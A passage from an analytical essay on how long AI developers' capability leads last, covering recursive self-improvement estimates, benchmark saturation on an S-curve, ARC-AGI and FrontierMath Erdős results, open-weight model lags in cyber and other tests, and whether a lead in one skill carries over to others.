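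Forecasters can make such an estimate without imagining how a superhuman mind thinks. If a billion AI workers as good as the best human experts could build molecular machines within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, forecasters would at least know which extra ability or resource to argue about. Epoch AI found only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and calculated that it could double in size within weeks.

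Amodei's forecast covers all of biology, so checking it this way would require breaking it down into particular drugs and trials. Doing so would also show where a lead in intelligence matters. A lead would help little with a drug that needs a fixed five-year trial, but it would help a great deal if better reasoning could identify in advance which of 50 drugs will fail.

### Whether a lead in AI research feeds itself

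A better AI model can help its developer build the next one, whereas a better drug doesn't help chemists discover another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that this is already happening. It reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although progress need not have increased by the same factor.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this feedback would be strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Their calculation has three steps.

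1. Training methods have become about three times as efficient each year, so developers can reach the same capability with a third of the computing power. A tripling adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests.
2. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so a tripling of effort has gone with a tripling of efficiency.
3. To keep up that pace without more outside inputs, seven extra points of capability would have to triple research effort. That is about 15% per point, and anything higher would make progress accelerate.

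Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a productivity gain of 9% per point, so a seven-point rise would less than double research effort. They conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be strengthening.

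The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, as the researchers say, and a smaller gain would make their conclusion safer. But an average can hide a recent rise. If the whole gain had come from the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. In a note about the work, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, calls the calibration "very loose". Two of the researchers write there that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

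The need to run experiments could also slow AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other work. If computing power for experiments is the bottleneck, better ideas will help less, and the developer with the most chips will have an advantage.

AI systems may also use up the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. The news site The Decoder describes a METR study of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times as fast. Each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. Six AI models then tried to improve an already highly optimised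 version but contributed little.

Yet feedback can widen a lead long before reaching the threshold. The second step of the calculation implies a β of about 1 in the formula for rivals who work separately, so a developer with twice the staff and twice the computing power for research would eventually have methods twice as efficient as its rival's. Feedback makes the next improvement easier, which has the same effect as lowering β. With feedback of 9% per point, β falls to about 0.44, and the same developer's methods end up almost five times as efficient as its rival's. Its lead on the Epoch index is then about ten points, compared with about four and a half without feedback. At the threshold, β reaches zero and the lead grows without limit.

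That lead would take time to build. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. If a developer needs months to train and deploy a new model, its rival has those months to respond.

The calculation also assumes that neither side learns from the other. At the present pace of tripling each year, a rival that can copy every method within six months stays within a factor of about 1.7 of the leader, however strong the feedback is inside the leading company. If feedback raised the pace to a factor of ten a year, the same six-month delay would leave the rival behind by a factor of 3.2. Cunningham and colleagues warn that during an acceleration, small differences in developers' technical skill could become large differences in power. The risk is greatest if the leading developer also learns to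 keep its methods secret, because its rivals then have to make every improvement themselves.

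## Which capabilities level off first, and where leads remain

Capabilities don't all level off at the same time. Two AI developers can score nearly the same on an old test while one is far ahead on a newer one, so a tie on the old test is weak evidence that neither leads.

### Two rivals on the same curve

Scores on a test often follow an S-curve. They rise slowly while most questions are too hard, then quickly, then slowly again once few hard questions remain. A simple version is

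f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5t))

where f(t) is the share of questions that a developer's best system gets right, and t is the number of months since that share passed 50%. Suppose two developers follow this curve and one is always four months ahead.

| Leader's position | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap | Follower's failures for each failure by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months past the midpoint | 73% | 27% | 46 points | 2.7 |
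| 6 months past the midpoint | 95% | 73% | 22 points | 5.7 |
| 12 months past the midpoint | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 points | 7.3 |

The score gap exceeds ten points for only about a year. But the follower is still four months behind at the end, and the ratio in the last column keeps rising towards 7.4. The scores make this lead hard to see, much as draws make it hard to see the difference between two chess engines.

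The remaining gap is also hard to detect. When the leader is two months past the midpoint, a test of about seven questions gives it a 95% chance of coming out ahead. Ten months later, the same chance requires about 250 questions. Errors in the answer key also make the gap look smaller. If the key is wrong for 2% of the questions, the follower appears to fail only 1.7 times as often as the leader.

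Such a small gap can still matter in long tasks. Suppose the test measures single steps and a job requires 100 of them, all done correctly. With the scores in the last row, the leader would finish the job 78% of the time and the follower 16%.

In a domain that keeps growing steadily, the gap never closes, as the earlier examples of chess ratings and chip density showed. Real rivals don't follow identical curves, and a follower can speed up. But this model helps distinguish a follower that is catching up from a test that has too few hard questions left to measure the lead. People often confuse the two because both can narrow the gap in scores.

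### The same models on old and new tests

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, has made several versions of its test. In ARC-AGI-1, the player has to find the rule behind a few coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal.

Two models that scored one point apart on ARC-AGI-1 were about 33 points apart on the newer ARC-AGI-3. On ARC-AGI-1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026, and OpenAI reported 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra in September. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored 30.16% and Astra 62.7%.

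Some of that gap comes from timing, because Astra's result is six weeks newer. The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, matters even more. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, compares two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a bigger difference than the gap between Astra and Opus 5.

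OpenAI had complained about this before in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reported the effect of similar settings on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, that model had scored only 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action. ARC Prize answered that a standard setup makes comparisons between companies fair. The Standard harness is the right one for comparing Astra with Opus 5, but the result depends on skill at taking notes as well as skill at the games.

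A hidden gap also reappeared in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, revised its main index. It added harder tests, dropped some saturated questions and based 60% of the index on tests with private questions or answers. The best open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, went from three points behind the best model overall to 12 points behind, at 46 against 58. Its developer had not yet released the parameters, so the gap was even larger for models that people could already download.

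Harder questions could produce this widening, as in the S-curve model. Private questions could too, because developers can tune their systems to public tests. Epoch AI warns that such tuning can make some models look better than they are. Artificial Analysis made its tests harder and more private at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

The contrast is sharpest in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of an exam that Epoch AI built from research-level problems with known answers. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98%, so the exam can no longer separate Astra from a better system. Epoch AI has since made a test from problems that nobody had solved.

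Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each made one attempt at 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each attempt had a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A solution counted only if the model wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

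Two solved problems are weak evidence for ranking models. A rival with a 3% chance of solving each problem, which matches Astra's score, would solve none of the 68 about 13% of the time. But Epoch AI's further attempts make luck an unlikely explanation for Astra's two successes. Astra solved one problem in six out of six attempts and the other in four out of four, and no solution cost more than $300. So Astra was probably better than its rivals at those two problems. The other 66 can't be used to rank the models, because the test gives no partial credit.

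Astra's 98% and 3% also measure different skills. A model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Adamczewski and Bloom accept in *FrontierMath Erdős* that their scores may therefore substantially understate mathematical ability.

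By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the new test's 68 open problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month, which it produced with an unreleased model. OpenAI didn't produce these proofs under Epoch AI's fixed budget, so they can't be scored against Fable 5.1's zero. But they illustrate how rankings of public models can miss a lead held by an unreleased model.

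### How long leads last

GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest stay, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

These figures measure how long each model ranked first, so they partly reflect release schedules. If two equally good developers each release a model every 14 weeks and take turns, the lead changes every seven weeks. A company can also replace its own leading model without losing first place.

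Some changes of leader may also be due to measurement error. In one edition of the index, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3 points and Claude Fable 5 161.0, with uncertainty ranges of more than ten points around each. Some of the same errors probably affect both scores, so the ranking may be more reliable than the overlapping ranges suggest, but a gap of 0.3 points is still too small to treat as a meaningful lead.

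Even so, progress has continued. Using data up to late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. The leaders kept pace with each other while the index rose, which is consistent with their having similar capabilities rather than having reached a limit.

The top places were still changing in autumn 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 23 October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings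 as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Yet Fable 5.2 was only eighth in the general ranking on Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) for the last week of November. Google had the top three places in general use, one of them tied with a Meta model, while Anthropic had the top three in building web pages. In the Elo ratings Arena calculates from the votes, Gemini 4 Carbon was 25 points ahead of Fable 5.2 in general use, which corresponds to an expected score of 54%. Fable 5.2 was 53 points ahead in web pages, an expected score of 58%. The general gap may be narrower because voters can't tell apart two good answers to an everyday question.

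A lead can also be measured by how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, whose parameters are private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of this lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds tests of hacking skill. The AISI figures are for mid-2026, and the others are from Epoch AI.

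| What the test measured | Date | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Overall index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks | mid-2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | mid-2026 | almost 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Followers seem to be catching up in cyber capabilities, since AISI's newer estimate of their lag is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it found through most of 2025. The newer estimate is also shorter than Epoch AI's, but AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and models. The research group Lyptus put the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

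Followers were further behind in long attacks, as we would expect from the arithmetic of 100 steps. AISI's main example was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the long-attack results as weaker evidence than those from its 70 short tasks because they come from only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of the long plan.

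The same lag in months can represent different gaps in ability. According to Epoch AI, the four-month lag of early 2026 equaled about eight points on its overall index, but four months can mean a much larger gap after a sudden advance. In April, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began, from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also judged Mythos Preview a major advance in building working attacks. AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict how soon open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

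Later tests support the warning. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, significantly below the latest leading models. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, had already come to a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2.

For some purposes, though, a six-month-old ability is good enough. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A fix points an attacker towards the flaw, so this is presumably easier than finding an unknown flaw. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown serious flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS. A defender with the better model can find flaws first, but this doesn't protect users if the fixes reach them too slowly.

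### What makes a capability level off late

Nobody has systematically tested which capabilities saturate last. People have suggested several properties that might delay it, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Leads can remain where answers are hard to check. Developers can train a system quickly on tasks that a computer can mark, but they can't do the same where experts have to judge each answer. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a mathematics contest called First Proof, in which 30 experts reviewed 39 submissions from AI systems. The organisers would have to repeat that work for every new system. Automatic marking can also mislead. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on one well-known coding test.

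If capabilities level off sooner where answers are easy to check, Lean should speed this up in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof once someone has written it in Lean. Erdős problems have been solved rapidly, which fits this explanation, but better mathematical reasoning could explain it just as well.

Reed's main argument is that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that companies lack the private records they would need for most work. Programmers put their code on the internet, but negotiators and generals mostly left commentary about what they did. He compares learning from that commentary to training a chess program on articles about chess instead of games. He calls part of this argument a guess, and no experiment has tested it directly. Artificial Analysis keeps its private test questions from developers, but its tests don't measure what a developer could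 gain from private training data.

Slow physical experiments should also delay saturation, since a system can't learn from a result that doesn't exist yet. But they hold both rivals to the same timetable, as the last section explained, so a domain may stay far from its ceiling without anyone having a long lead in it. The delay probably depends on how slowly results arrive, not on whether the work is physical. PYMNTS reports that Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. In sorting, it is clear within seconds whether a part is in the right bin, but a drug trial can take years to produce a result.

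Returns to running more copies, or to letting one copy work longer, are easier to measure. In Lyptus's cyber tests, with a budget of two million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours. With ten million, it could handle tasks that take 10.5 hours. Returns were lower on the Erdős problems. Epoch AI spent about 11 times as much on all its attempts with Astra as on the original run, and the number of solved problems rose from two to five. It made 172 attempts at most of the remaining problems without solving any. Its extra attempts weren't systematic, so the figures are only a rough guide to what more money would buy.

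These returns can help followers as well as leaders. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $12.50 per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one attempt by Claude, the better model, would therefore buy about 45 by DeepSeek. A follower can recover part of the leader's advantage by making many attempts, provided someone can recognise a successful one.

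Adaptive opponents could keep a contest from ever saturating. In the S-curve model, if defenders improve so fast that the midpoint moves a month later every month, the leader stays at 73% and the follower at 27% for as long as this goes on, although both keep improving. By contrast, the video game *Slay the Spire* doesn't adapt to its players, and the best AI models took only six months to go from struggling with it to winning over 90% of attempts at its basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart.

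That argument rests on a model and one game, and there is little direct evidence. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its results can't show how quickly an attacker's advantage would disappear against a defender who responds. The attacks on the Go program KataGo suggest that a strong system can keep losing to new opponents long after it has learned to beat the old ones.

### Whether a lead carries over

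If capabilities level off at different times, the developer that leads in the last one still improving might use that lead to win everywhere else, or some other skill might hold it back.

The argument that a lead in one area carries over to others begins with AI research, where being ahead can make it easier to get further ahead. Many forecasters expect the resulting improvement to spread to every kind of mental work. Reed, who rejects this view, calls it almost the default story of AI progress.

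Test scores give it some support, because abilities tend to rise together. On Epoch AI's index, the score of OpenAI's best model rose from 150 in August 2025 to 166 in September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the second score by field, giving Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. If the scales are comparable, the 6-point gap between the two fields is much smaller than the 16-point overall improvement in 13 months.

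But rivals have improved generally too, so a developer's lead in one field doesn't necessarily extend to others. On the Epoch index, Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. TecAdmin reports that in Anthropic's own November figures, Fable 5.2 beat the company's previous models on most tests but trailed Gemini 4 Carbon on AutomationBench. These differences are small, and Epoch scores shift as new results come in, but the pattern is what we would expect if developers gain their leads by working on particular skills.

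Reed's argument about practice explains why such leads might stay separate. A company could automate AI research completely and still lack the records it would need to train a good negotiator. Its systems couldn't generate those records in a simulation, he argues, because nobody knows in advance how customers, voters or enemies will react. Simulated practice would only make them better at tests that stand in for the real task. A sufficiently capable system could perhaps learn on the job, but Reed doubts that anyone could develop one without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

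Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count somewhat against him. The benchmark's games make players discover the rules for themselves, and with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in learning from so little experience. However, the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and Astra could have practised on similar ones. Learning a small game in a few dozen moves is also much easier than learning to run a company from its first few deals.

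Even a large lead may help little if a project depends on the leader's weakest skill. Suppose a project needs mathematics, software and negotiation, and fails if any of them fails. If their chances of success are independent, the project's chance of success is the product of the three.

| | Mathematics | Software | Negotiation | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 99% | 90% | 50% | 45% |
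| Developer B | 90% | 90% | 60% | 49% |

A makes a tenth as many mathematical mistakes as B but still succeeds less often. A's chance of success would stay at 45% even if it made no mathematical mistakes, but would rise to 53% if its negotiators were as good as B's.

Multiplying the chances assumes that strength in one skill can't make up for weakness in another, but it often can. A could hire human negotiators with the money it earns from mathematics, or choose projects that need less negotiation. It could also use a rival's model for the negotiation, but only with the rival's permission. OpenAI already restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers.

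A model's weakest skill seems to matter more in whole jobs than in single tests. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. It concluded that the models could not yet automate its work, even though AI systems had saturated its hardest mathematics exam. This was a small test by one organisation, and the missing skills may improve quickly now that someone is measuring them.

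If Reed is right, a lead that can't spread may last longer where it is. A developer whose systems work in thousands of hospitals would collect records of what did and didn't help patients, and its systems could learn from those records. A rival with a better general model would have to find hospitals willing to use the model before it could start to catch up.
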